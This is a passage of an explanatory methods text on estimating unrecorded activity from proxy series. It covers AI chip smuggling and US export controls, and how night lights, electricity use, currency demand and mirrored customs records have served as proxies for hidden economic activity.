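# Estimating unrecorded AI compute and model use from proxy series

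## What goes unrecorded, and which records stand in for it

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Some of those chips reach China without one, and no public register in either country records how many. In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The 90% interval, the range that Epoch AI believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

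Epoch AI had no count of chips to start from, so it used US indictments, press investigations and reporters' tallies of dealers in the Chinese grey market, all compiled for other purposes. Such records form a proxy series when a researcher uses them to estimate an activity that nobody recorded. Customs returns, chip sales, electricity use, word frequencies and web searches can serve as proxies for other unrecorded parts of the AI economy.

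### Compute and its unit

"Compute" means computing power. Developers use it for training models, for research experiments and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that do many calculations in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about the near future of AI, defines an AI chip as one that scores at least 4,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US regulators use, and that also meets a minimum for performance per unit of chip area. This cut-off is just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021.

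Chip counts are a poor measure of compute because one chip may do several times the work of another. Researchers therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page explains, they divide the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The converted figure can be much lower or higher than the chip count. In Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, one merchant's 60 A100s come to 19 H100e, while roughly 80,000 chips in the largest case, many of them newer models, come to about 141,000. The unit reflects only peak arithmetic speed, so Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e even though it has more memory than the H100 and is better for many jobs.

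The distinction between stock and flow matters as much as the unit. A stock is the number of chips held at a given date, and a flow is the number arriving (or sold) over a period. The two can diverge quickly. According to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), recorded sales of H100s and H200s peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 23,000 by the last quarter of 2025. The drop hardly affected the stock of those chips, which Nvidia executives said in February 2026 were sold out in the cloud. Epoch AI's 660,000 is a running total of flows, so it roughly equals the stock of smuggled chips in China only if few have broken down or left the country.

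Forecasters want these quantities because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. How much compute China has depends heavily on how many chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired some 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.5 million at the bottom of the interval and 2.8 million at the top. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the difference between the two totals equals about eight months of growth. The total also affects how much difference export policy would make. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American rule of January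 2026 could let up to a million H200s into China. That would enlarge the country's stock by two thirds on the low total and by little more than a third on the high one.

### The restrictions and their dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued its first general controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), followed a year later. It kept the China-wide licence requirement and took effect on 17 November 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes. Since then, the requirement has also depended on the buyer's parent company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS repeated in May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs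 a licence even if it takes delivery in Singapore or Malaysia.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with these limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, by the time the Commerce Department also required a licence for that chip in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

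President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and BIS wrote the decision into a rule the next month. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, when it reportedly halted production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. In mid-March its chief executive said that production would restart. The January rule therefore came at least some months before any legal flow of the chips.

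The value of a smuggled chip changed at each of these dates. A proxy series that starts before April 2025 and continues past it therefore covers two different markets, and may need a different multiplier for each.

AI companies set their own, separate rules for access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes mainland China. OpenAI began blocking traffic to its programming interface from unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also introduced an export control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, but BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

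### Four quantities without a public count

Several parties each hold part of the record of smuggled chips. The manufacturer knows its first buyer, customs offices along the route hold declarations, and the final user knows which chips it has. Nobody combines these records in public, and where there is smuggling, at least one of them is usually false. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, gives an idea of how much a private record can show. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 are unaccounted for but were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore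 has investigated the company over possible false declarations on servers it sent to Malaysia.

No register of AI chips exists yet, but one could be created. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drafts the regulatory text for an AI chip notification requirement. For now, estimators use court cases, press reports, counts of dealers, and the gap between one country's recorded exports and its partner's recorded imports.

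Capacity rented abroad is harder to trace, because a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre ships nothing across a border. The operator knows who is paying and for how much, but it treats that as business information and has had no duty to publish it. Lists of chip owners help little because, as Epoch AI notes about its own ownership data, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate series for the compute that developers use. Analysts mostly estimate rented capacity by subtracting the chips whose owners and users are known from total chip sales. Sales by region used to offer a further hint. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* relays a JPMorgan finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began. That share was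 always an imprecise measure, because chips need not go to the billing address, and Nvidia stopped disclosing it in July 2025.

The third quantity is the capacity of undeclared data centres, meaning sites whose computing power no owner or government has announced. The operator knows this capacity, and the local electricity supplier and the authorities that approved the building probably do too. Outsiders know only what somebody chooses to announce or what they can verify from a distance. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who chart AI clusters using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason, and they leave China out of their chart of planned expansion.

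Estimates of national shares of AI compute depend on which records are used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses a dataset of known machines, puts the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which relies mainly on customs records, puts their shares of compute since 2022 at 72% and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. The two estimates cover different periods and hardware, so they need not agree. Their gaps also differ, since a list of known machines omits unannounced sites and customs records miss chips shipped under false descriptions. For single sites, the buildings and their power supply serve as proxies.

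Unlike the other quantities in this section, model use by barred users is completely logged, because every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers with an account and a network address. Providers have commercial and privacy reasons not to publish these logs. Even if published, the logs would not reliably identify barred users, because those who hide their location appear to be in a permitted country. Researchers therefore look for the effects of use in places the provider does not control, such as the vocabulary of published text and the volume of web searches.

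### Unrecorded, illegal, concealed

Unrecorded activity should not be confused with illegal or secret activity. Renting out computing capacity looked lawful and many companies did it openly, but no public record measured it. For years BIS advised that supplying computing capacity lay outside its export regulations, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. The October 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China without specifying whether rented time counted, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres sprang up in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. When the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, BIS did not regard cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In April 2026 Epoch AI still described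 such renting as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening.

The law has since changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), summed over the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Compute for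 commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

The legality of the earlier rentals is now in dispute. BIS says that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) expresses doubt that the bureau has the statutory authority for all of the new rule, because the Remote Access Security Act has still not become law. This evidence doesn't justify labelling an estimate of rented capacity for 2025 as either illegal use or entirely legal use.

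The other quantities differ in whose rules, if any, they break. Exporting a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law, but reselling it inside China breaks no Chinese law, so dealers advertise and journalists could count the dealers. An unannounced data centre full of Chinese-made chips may break no rule anywhere. A person in Shanghai who uses Claude through a borrowed account breaches Anthropic's terms and has to hide from Anthropic, but may not need to hide from anyone else.

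Concealment is the main obstacle to estimation because it removes the traces that estimators work from. Illegality gives people a reason to hide, but it also produces indictments, which are among the best records available. The November rule will probably both encourage concealment and create new records. Data centres now have to find out who their end users are, though little of that information is likely to become public. Malaysia's trade minister has said that operators there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But a Chinese company that rented compute openly in 2025 may have reason to rent through an intermediary in 2027, so a method that worked on the 2025 market could miss part of the 2027 market.

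## When a recorded series can stand in for an unrecorded one

Economists were using proxies to measure hidden activity long before AI chip smuggling began. They have estimated economic growth from night lights, tax evasion from banknotes and missing imports from mismatched customs records. The arithmetic is much the same in each case, and critics have had decades to find weaknesses in the older studies. Concealment, which leaves only part of an activity on record, is a separate problem. We assume for now that nobody changes their behavior in response to the measurement.

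### The model and its error

Take a region whose utility records 100 units of electricity use in a year. An unannounced data centre uses some of that electricity, and households, factories and offices use the rest. An outsider who wants to know the data centre's computing power can write:

x = k·y + z

The proxy x is the recorded electricity use, and y is the unrecorded activity, here the data centre's computing power in H100e. The conversion ratio k is the amount of electricity that one H100e uses. The baseline z is the electricity that has nothing to do with the data centre. Solving for y gives the estimate:

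y = (x − z) / k

If everyone else uses 97 of 100 units, the data centre uses the other 3. If one unit is enough to run 10,000 H100e for the year, the data centre has 30,000 H100e.

The outsider doesn't know k and z exactly and has to work with approximations, k′ and z′. The estimate is then y′ = (x − z′) / k′. Putting k·y + z in place of x, and comparing the result with the true y, gives the relative error:

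(y′ − y) / y = (z − z′) / (k′·y) + (k − k′) / k′

The last term is the error in the conversion ratio, and it changes the estimate by roughly the same percentage. A k′ that is 10% too high makes the estimate about 9% too low. A baseline error has a larger effect because the baseline term divides it by k′·y, the part of the proxy that belongs to the activity, which is only 3 units here. If the outsider puts everyone else's use at 96 units when it is really 97, the estimate rises from 30,000 to 40,000 H100e. At 98 units it falls to 20,000. An error of about 1% in the use by households and factories therefore changes the estimate for the data centre by a third.

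A data centre that used 60 of the 100 units would be far easier to measure, since the same one-unit mistake would shift the estimate by less than 2%. An error in the record has the same effect as an error in the baseline, so if the utility misreads its meters by one unit, the estimate for the smaller data centre is also out by a third.

An estimator can also use the formula to decide which input to improve. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a typical error of 1 unit in the baseline and 20% in k gives the estimate a typical error of about 39%. Halving the error in k reduces this to 35%, while halving the error in the baseline reduces it to 26%. When the activity is a small part of the proxy, most of the effort should go into estimating the baseline.

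### Six conditions

The estimate is only as good as the assumptions behind x, k and z. There are six of them.

| Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| The activity moves the proxy. | k is close to zero, and dividing by it turns random variation in the record into large apparent changes in the activity. |
| k is stable over time. | The estimator mistakes a change in k for a change in the activity. If new chips need a fifth less electricity for the same work, computing power seems to have fallen by a fifth. |
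| A k measured on open actors also holds for hidden ones. | Every estimate is wrong by the same factor, and a longer series does not expose the mistake. |
| The estimator knows the baseline. | The error grows in proportion as the activity's part of the proxy shrinks. |
| An anchor exists, meaning an independent observation of the activity. | The estimator can follow changes but has to assume the level. |
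| Whoever keeps the record has no stake in the answer. | x itself is wrong, probably in the direction that suits the record-keeper. |

An estimator can test some of these conditions. At data centres that publish both their electricity use and their chips, the estimator can check whether the two move together and whether the ratio between them is steady. Checking whether the same relationship holds for hidden actors is harder, because it requires the missing observations. An unannounced site might have older chips than the announced sites, or leave its chips idle for more of the day. The estimator would then apply the wrong k, and nothing in the data would look odd.

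A source's stake in the answer is easy to overlook when its record looks technical. Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites may be accurate, but Nvidia made the chips and would prefer to find them where they are supposed to be.

### Changes without an anchor

For two dates, the model gives x₂ − x₁ = k·(y₂ − y₁) + (z₂ − z₁). If the baseline is unchanged, the last term is zero and the change in the activity is the change in the proxy divided by k. Suppose the region's electricity use rises from 100 to 103 units while everyone else's use stays constant. The data centre has added 30,000 H100e, whether everyone else's constant use is 96, 97 or 98 units. An estimator who knows neither the baseline nor k can still tell that the activity rose, and whether it rose, for example, twice as much this year as last.

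The level is another matter. If nobody has ever observed y, an estimator can double k and halve every value of y, and the utility's record will look exactly the same. It will also look the same if the estimator adds 10,000 H100e to every year and takes one unit off the baseline. More years of data are no help, since each of them fits both versions equally well. It takes an anchor to tell the versions apart, for instance an inspection that counts the chips on a known date. One count is enough to find k if the baseline is known. If neither is known, it takes counts from two dates between which the number of chips changed. (Statisticians who spread an annual total over quarters split the work in the same way: the total provides the level and the proxy provides the shape.)

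Percentage growth needs more care than absolute change because it depends on the starting level, and therefore on the baseline. In the example, the data centre's use doubles from 3 units to 6. A baseline of 96 would make it seem to grow by 75%, from 4 to 7, and a baseline of 98 by 150%, from 2 to 5. If we know the baseline, we can calculate the growth rate without knowing k, because k cancels out when we divide one year's estimate by another's.

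All of this assumes that everyone else's electricity use stays constant. If it grows by 1%, that growth accounts for almost a third of the three-unit rise.

### Night lights and economic growth

Poor countries often have unreliable national accounts, so their true growth rate is partly unrecorded. *Measuring economic growth from outer space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) uses the light that satellites record at night as a proxy for it. The paper estimates growth rather than levels, which is sensible because visible light depends on both population density and income per head, as the same economists explain in *A Bright Idea for Measuring Economic Growth* (2011). A bright region may therefore be rich or just densely populated.

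Their method averages the official growth rate and the growth rate predicted from lights, treating both as imperfect measures of true growth. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for each measure is inversely proportional to the variance of its error. For countries with poor accounts, the two measures got roughly equal weight, because the official growth figures were about as unreliable as the predictions from lights. Such a country that reported 6% growth while its lights implied 2% would get a combined estimate of about 4%. The combined estimates differed from official ones by up to three percentage points a year. Lights added little in countries with good accounts, according to the Henderson and colleagues working paper.

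The calculation depends on the economists' assumption that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This is plausible for errors caused by clouds and faulty sensors, which have no connection with a statistics office's mistakes. But both measures would miss farm income that surveyors never record and that produces no light, and averaging them would not correct the omission.

Lights also made estimates possible for areas without national accounts. Henderson and colleagues found that, over 17 years in sub-Saharan Africa, incomes grew about a third of a percentage point a year faster away from the coast than on it. Incomes in regions without malaria grew between a third and two thirds of a point a year faster than in malarial ones, while those around the largest cities grew no faster than in the hinterland. These comparisons are valid only if k is the same in both of the areas compared.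 If electrification was spreading faster inland, for example, lights would have grown there without an equal rise in income. A third of a point a year adds up to only about 6% over 17 years, so a fairly small difference in k could produce the result.

#### Lights as a check on the record-keeper

Governments compile GDP figures and benefit when they are high, while satellite operators have no such interest in their measurements of light at night. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) therefore used night-time lights to test official GDP figures. A summary of the paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes the lights as largely immune to manipulation. If two countries brighten by the same amount and one reports much more growth, that country's figures should be checked.

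Martinez compared countries by the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light (the elasticity of GDP with respect to lights) and found that it was larger in autocracies. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*, an earlier version of the study used Freedom House scores to sort countries into free (below two), partly free (two to four), and not free (above four). In the 2022 paper, Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by approximately 35%, so an autocracy whose economy actually grows by 4% would report 5.4%.

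A real difference in k would produce the same gap. Autocracies might have economies that produce more output for each extra lamp, without anyone falsifying the figures. In the April 2018 version, Martinez tested whether economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation or electrification could explain the gap, and found that they could not. The timing is more persuasive evidence of manipulation. The gap was wider before elections, and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid and so no longer benefited from looking poor. The temptation to exaggerate grows in the months before an election, while the structure of the economy stays the same. The evidence for manipulation is therefore good, though the 35% figure still depends on the controls having captured most of the real differences between autocracies and other countries.

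It also uses democracies as the baseline. In a CESifo working paper, Ho Fai Chan used lights to look for exaggeration in democracies and found some. An overstatement of around 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in voters' intention to support the incumbent. That result held when each country had its own elasticity, so it doesn't depend on k being the same everywhere. If democracies exaggerate too, the 35% is only the additional exaggeration in autocracies, and their total exaggeration is larger.

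### Electricity and the shadow economy

Official output in the former Soviet Union collapsed after 1989, but electricity use fell much less. In *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996) took the difference as a sign that production had moved out of the official statistics. They estimated the unofficial economy of sixteen countries from 1989 to 1994, defining it as value added that firms or people left unrecorded through deliberate misreporting or evasion.

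Kaufmann and Kaliberda use the growth of electricity use as a proxy for the growth of the whole economy, official and unofficial together, because electricity use and GDP tend to grow at about the same rate around the world. They then subtract recorded official GDP, which is the baseline in the model's terms, to get the unofficial economy. Growth rates alone don't give the unofficial economy's initial size, so they had to assume it. For every former Soviet republic, they took the unofficial share in 1989 to be 12% of total activity, about the middle of the 10 to 15% range from earlier research on the Soviet second economy.

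In Ukraine, electricity use was flat in 1990 and then fell by 2.2%, 6.2%, 7.8% and 11.7% over the next four years. If the whole economy is set at 100 in 1989 and assumed to move with electricity use, it was at about 75 in 1994. Official output fell from 88 to 38.9 over the same period, so the unofficial economy grew from 12 to 36.6, or 48.5% of the total.

Kaufmann and Kaliberda discussed at length whether k had stayed constant. Poor maintenance and the need to heat and light half-empty factories raise the electricity used per unit of output. Higher prices, more efficient equipment and a shift away from heavy industry lower it. Firms may also have under-reported their electricity use, which would make the total economy look too small. Kaufmann and Kaliberda excluded Kyrgyzstan, where spare generating capacity had led people to replace other fuels with electricity, and Armenia, where the data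 were unreliable. They then repeated the calculation with less convenient assumptions. In one version, they assumed that electricity use changed by 1.15% for each 1% change in output in former Soviet republics outside the Baltics, against 1% in the Baltics and 0.9% in Central and Eastern Europe. In another, they assumed that each unit of output in the non-Baltic republics had come to need 5% more electricity. Ukraine's estimated unofficial share fell to 45.7% and 44.3% respectively.

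For Ukraine, Kaufmann and Kaliberda also had surveys to use as a rough check. Between 1993 and 1995, businesses outside the state sector put the unofficial part of their activity at between 47% and 59%, and a thinner sample suggested a third or more for state enterprises. Respondents were describing their own evasion, and the samples changed from year to year, but the results are consistent with an estimate in the high forties. For most of the other countries, Kaufmann and Kaliberda had only the electricity figures and the assumed share of 12%.

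#### How the base year fixes the level

Kaufmann and Kaliberda wrote that a different starting share, such as 8% or 16%, would have changed the 1994 result only minimally. A little algebra shows when that is true. Let s₀ be the assumed unofficial share in the base year. Let G be official output in a later year as a fraction of its base-year value, and E the same for the whole economy as inferred from electricity. The unofficial share in the later year is then:

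s = 1 − (1 − s₀)·G/E

Changing the starting assumption changes the final estimate by G/E times as much. In Ukraine, G was 0.44 and E was 0.75, so G/E was about 0.59, and assuming one more percentage point in 1989 raises the 1994 estimate by only about 0.59 of a point.

The true starting share is in dispute. Feige and Urban, in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, collected the rival figures. For Ukraine, Alexeev and Pyle had arrived at 25.3% from surveys of Soviet émigrés, while Kim had found 6.6% in unpublished Soviet surveys of family budgets. With Kaufmann and Kaliberda's growth figures for Ukraine, the candidates lead to these results:

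| Assumed unofficial share in 1989 | Unofficial share in 1994 | Size in 1994 as a multiple of 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (Kim) | 45% | 5.2 |
| 8% | 46% | 4.3 |
| 12% (Kaufmann and Kaliberda) | 48% | 3.0 |
| 16% | 51% | 2.4 |
| 25.3% (Alexeev and Pyle) | 56% | 1.7 |

Kaufmann and Kaliberda were right about the unofficial economy's share in Ukraine, which is between 45% and 56% in all the disputed estimates. Their finding that the unofficial economy had virtually tripled is much less certain, because it could have grown fivefold or by only two thirds.

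Ukraine is also a favourable case, because its official economy shrank much faster than its electricity use. Where the two move together, G/E is close to one and the estimated share stays close to the assumed starting share. Feige and Urban extended the estimates to 25 countries and to 2001. For Kazakhstan, a starting share of 12% gave an average of 10.3% over the period, and a starting share of 32.8% gave an average of 31.5%. The starting shares and the resulting averages both differ by about 21 points, so the electricity data contributed almost nothing to the estimated level.

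If official output grows sufficiently faster than electricity use, the formula gives an impossible result, a negative unofficial economy. With a starting share of 12%, this happens once G exceeds E by about 14%. Feige and Urban found negative shares in some years for ten countries, including Poland, Romania, Estonia and Belarus. Poland's recorded output grew by an average of 2.2% a year between 1989 and 2001, while the total inferred from electricity shrank by 0.7% a year. Compounding those averages from Poland's assumed starting share of 15.7% gives an unofficial share of about minus 19% in 2001. Poland probably came to use less electricity per unit of output, in which case k had fallen and the efficiency gain appeared in the calculation as a decline in the unofficial economy.

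Higher starting shares removed the negative values in six former Soviet republics, though not in Armenia, and left the estimates for Central and Eastern Europe unchanged. This is weak support for the higher shares, because a large enough starting share will keep any series above zero, and Kim's lower figures would have produced more negative values than before. The estimates were also a poor match for the amounts that national statisticians had begun to add to GDP for unobserved activity. The two were close for Kazakhstan, at 20.5% and 18.9%, but for Moldova the electricity method gave 58.9% and the statisticians 15.7%.

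Economists tried to repair the method by allowing for changes in k. Eilat and Zinnes regressed electricity use on electricity prices, industry's share of GDP and the private sector's share, and used only the part that these factors did not explain. When Feige and Urban tried to reproduce the regression, two coefficients came out at about a tenth of the published values, which Eilat confirmed were typing errors. More seriously, when Feige and Urban ran the regression on all 25 countries up to 2001, none of the three factors had a statistically significant effect.

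Lackó (2000), in *Hidden Economy*, criticised Kaufmann and Kaliberda's approach and instead based her estimates for 20 countries on household electricity use alone. Because this excludes factories, the collapse of heavy industry no longer directly distorts the result, but the method works only if hidden production uses household electricity. She found that the hidden economy grew everywhere early in the transition, then levelled off or grew further in the former Soviet countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States.

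Feige and Urban concluded that the method cannot give reliable levels but that its growth rates are still useful. This holds for the whole economy, whose growth is estimated from electricity use and an assumed elasticity, without a starting share for the unrecorded part. It is much less true of the unrecorded part itself. Their tables put its average growth at minus 78% a year in Poland and minus 247.5% a year in Romania, although nothing can shrink by more than 100%. The percentages are meaningless because the estimated level passes through zero.

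The same caution applies to their finding that a one-dollar fall in recorded output goes with a rise of 34 to 38 cents in unrecorded output. They calculated unrecorded output by subtracting recorded output from a total, so any error in the recorded figure appears in the unrecorded one with the opposite sign. The two would therefore tend to move in opposite directions even if nobody had changed jobs. The shadow economy may still cushion a slump, which is how they interpret the finding.

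### Cash and a baseline that nobody observed

People who evade tax often prefer cash, since it leaves no bank record. In 1983 Vito Tanzi, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, used this preference to estimate the size of the underground economy in the United States for each year. *Estimating Unaccounted Income*, from India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, describes his procedure. Tanzi first used data for 1930 to 1980 to fit an equation that predicts how much currency people hold from the level of taxes and several other influences. These included the share of wages in national income, because employers paid some wages in cash, whereas interest, dividends and rents almost always arrived by cheque.

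He then used the equation to make two predictions for each year. The first used the actual values of all the variables. The second set the tax variable to zero, or to its lowest value in the period, and left the rest unchanged. The difference between the two is the extra cash that people hold because of taxes. Multiplying this cash by the velocity of money (the income that each dollar supports in a year) gives an estimate of hidden income. In the model, the second prediction is the baseline and k is one divided by the velocity.

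Nobody has observed the modern United States without taxes, so this baseline is an extrapolation. If the extra cash is a small part of the total, a slight change in the shape of the fitted equation can change the estimate a great deal, as the one-unit mistake did for the data centre. Setting taxes to their lowest observed value reduces the extrapolation, but it requires assuming that there was no tax-driven evasion in the year with the lowest taxes.

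The procedure also needs two assumptions that *The Underground Economy and Tax Evasion in Pakistan* makes explicit. One is that high taxes directly cause underground activity, so the cash of a drug dealer who would use it at any tax rate is counted in the baseline. The other is that people mainly use currency to make underground transactions or store the proceeds. Many people in the former socialist countries used foreign banknotes, which Feige and Urban give as the reason nobody had yet applied the method there successfully. No one can observe the velocity of hidden cash, so estimators commonly use the velocity of legal money, which means applying a k from open actors to hidden ones.

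An older, simpler version also depends on a base year, as the electricity estimates do. As Ahmed and Ahmed describe it in the *Pakistan Development Review*, the estimator takes the ratio of currency to bank deposits in 1937–41, assumes that the United States had no underground economy in those years, and attributes the rise in the ratio by 1976 to taxes and other government restrictions. Any underground economy that existed in 1937–41 stays in the baseline. Edgar Feige argued in 1986 that Tanzi's equation was only a variant of this general approach. His *A Re-Examination of the 'Underground Economy' in the United States* argues that flaws in the equation's specification led Tanzi to underestimate unreported income significantly.

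#### The dispute over Australia

Australia is the clearest example of how far apart such choices can take two estimates. Christopher Bajada used his own currency method to put unrecorded income at around 15% of official GDP, large enough to worry the tax authorities and the compilers of the national accounts. Breusch (2005), in *Australia's Cash Economy*, rechecked the calculation and found that the result changed with the units of measurement. This was enough to discredit the estimate, because the size of a country's underground economy cannot depend on whether an economist counts in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Breusch also found that a single parameter inflated the estimate many times over.

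In 2006 Bajada accepted that his method had been faulty, reported another, more serious problem that he had found himself, and proposed to rely less on currency modelling and more on outside estimates. His new figures were up to two thirds lower. A reduction of two thirds would bring the original 15% of GDP down to about 5%. Breusch still objected in *Australia's underground economy* that the revised method counted some things twice, and added that the faults lay in Bajada's method, not in currency modelling generally.

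Harb and Bhattacharya (2008), in *Revealing Australia's underground economy*, also used a currency-demand model and estimated the underground economy at 2 to 3% of GDP. They took Austrian levels of taxes and welfare payments as the minimum, measured currency as a share of the total money supply, and assumed that legal and illegal money circulate at the same speed. Each is a defensible choice about z, x or k, but none is an observation of the underground economy. We can't tell from the currency figures alone whether 2% or 5% is nearer the truth.

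#### More indicators, same missing anchor

One response is to use several proxies at once. The "multiple indicators, multiple causes" (MIMIC) model treats the underground economy as a hidden variable that responds to causes such as taxes and affects indicators such as the demand for cash. Combining indicators can reduce the noise from any one of them, but it does not establish the level of the underground economy. As Feige and Urban point out, such models need an assumed starting value, just as the electricity method does, and estimators usually take it from another study.

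In *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, Breusch examined three applications, including the calibration of results to outside data, and called the method "subjective and pliable in practice". Dell'Anno and Schneider, who had written one of the three, defended their use of the model in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*. In a similar exchange ten years later, Schneider answered criticism from Feige by defending his documentation and calibration, and argued that the same objections applied to Feige's own estimates. Feige (2016) replied in *Professor Schneider’s Shadow Economy, What do we really know?* that Schneider's results suffered from conceptual flaws and arbitrary changes to the data, and that other researchers could not replicate them from the documentation.

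Schneider's point that Feige's estimates have the same weakness is fair, but it does not make his own more reliable. If two estimates both rest on an assumed level, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct, especially when one supplied the starting value for the other. Some later work uses evidence from outside the proxy. *Implausible Large Differences in the Sizes of Underground Economies* (2017) proposes a correction for double counting in MIMIC estimates and compares the results with survey methods and national accounts. One of the methods is to ask company managers what they know about hidden activity and use their answers to calibrate its size in firms. Managers may be mistaken or reluctant to talk, but they have seen some of the activity that the other methods estimate indirectly.

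## Gaps between two countries' customs records

A shipment between two countries should appear in two sets of records, whereas currency and electricity series each come from one. The exporting country's customs office records the shipment on departure, and the importing country's office records it on arrival. A trader with a reason to deceive one office may have no reason to deceive the other. Economists call the paired records mirror statistics, and the difference between them, the mirror gap, can serve as a proxy for concealed trade.

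### From two records to a residual

An analyst starts by choosing a product code. Nearly all countries classify goods by the Harmonized System, whose codes have the same meaning everywhere only up to the sixth digit, so two countries' records can't be matched in finer detail than that. Suppose the importing country recorded $150 million of a product from its partner, and the partner recorded $100 million of exports. The $50 million difference is called the mirror gap. Some of it would exist without smuggling, because the two customs offices value, date and classify goods differently. If the importer's figure was 10% above the exporter's in ordinary years, honest trade accounts for $110 million of the imports. The remaining $40 million is the residual, which may or may not be smuggling.

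Traders may have hidden goods on departure if recorded imports exceed recorded exports, as they do here, or on arrival if recorded exports are larger.

A study of chip smuggling also needs each country's own, unreconciled customs returns. BACI, a widely used trade database, merges the two countries' declarations into a single figure, which removes the gap. It also includes exports from Taiwan, where most AI chips are first shipped from, in a group called "Other Asia, nes" instead of listing them separately, as World Trade Atlas notes.

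### Missing imports in China

*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004), the best-known study of this kind, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product, mainly for 1998. The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tariff and value-added tax on a product. Tax evasion would produce this pattern, because it saves more money on heavily taxed goods.

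Fisman and Wei also found that a product's gap tended to be smaller when closely related products carried high taxes. An importer saves no tax by declaring one product as another that is taxed just as heavily, so the pattern suggests that some importers were mislabelling goods as well as understating their value.

Fisman and Wei did not need a precise figure for the ordinary gap. If China's figures had been 10% above Hong Kong's for every product, all the gaps would have shifted together, and their relationship with tax rates would have stayed the same. They only had to assume that innocent differences were unrelated to tax rates. As a result, their method measures how strongly evasion responds to tax rates much better than it measures total evasion.

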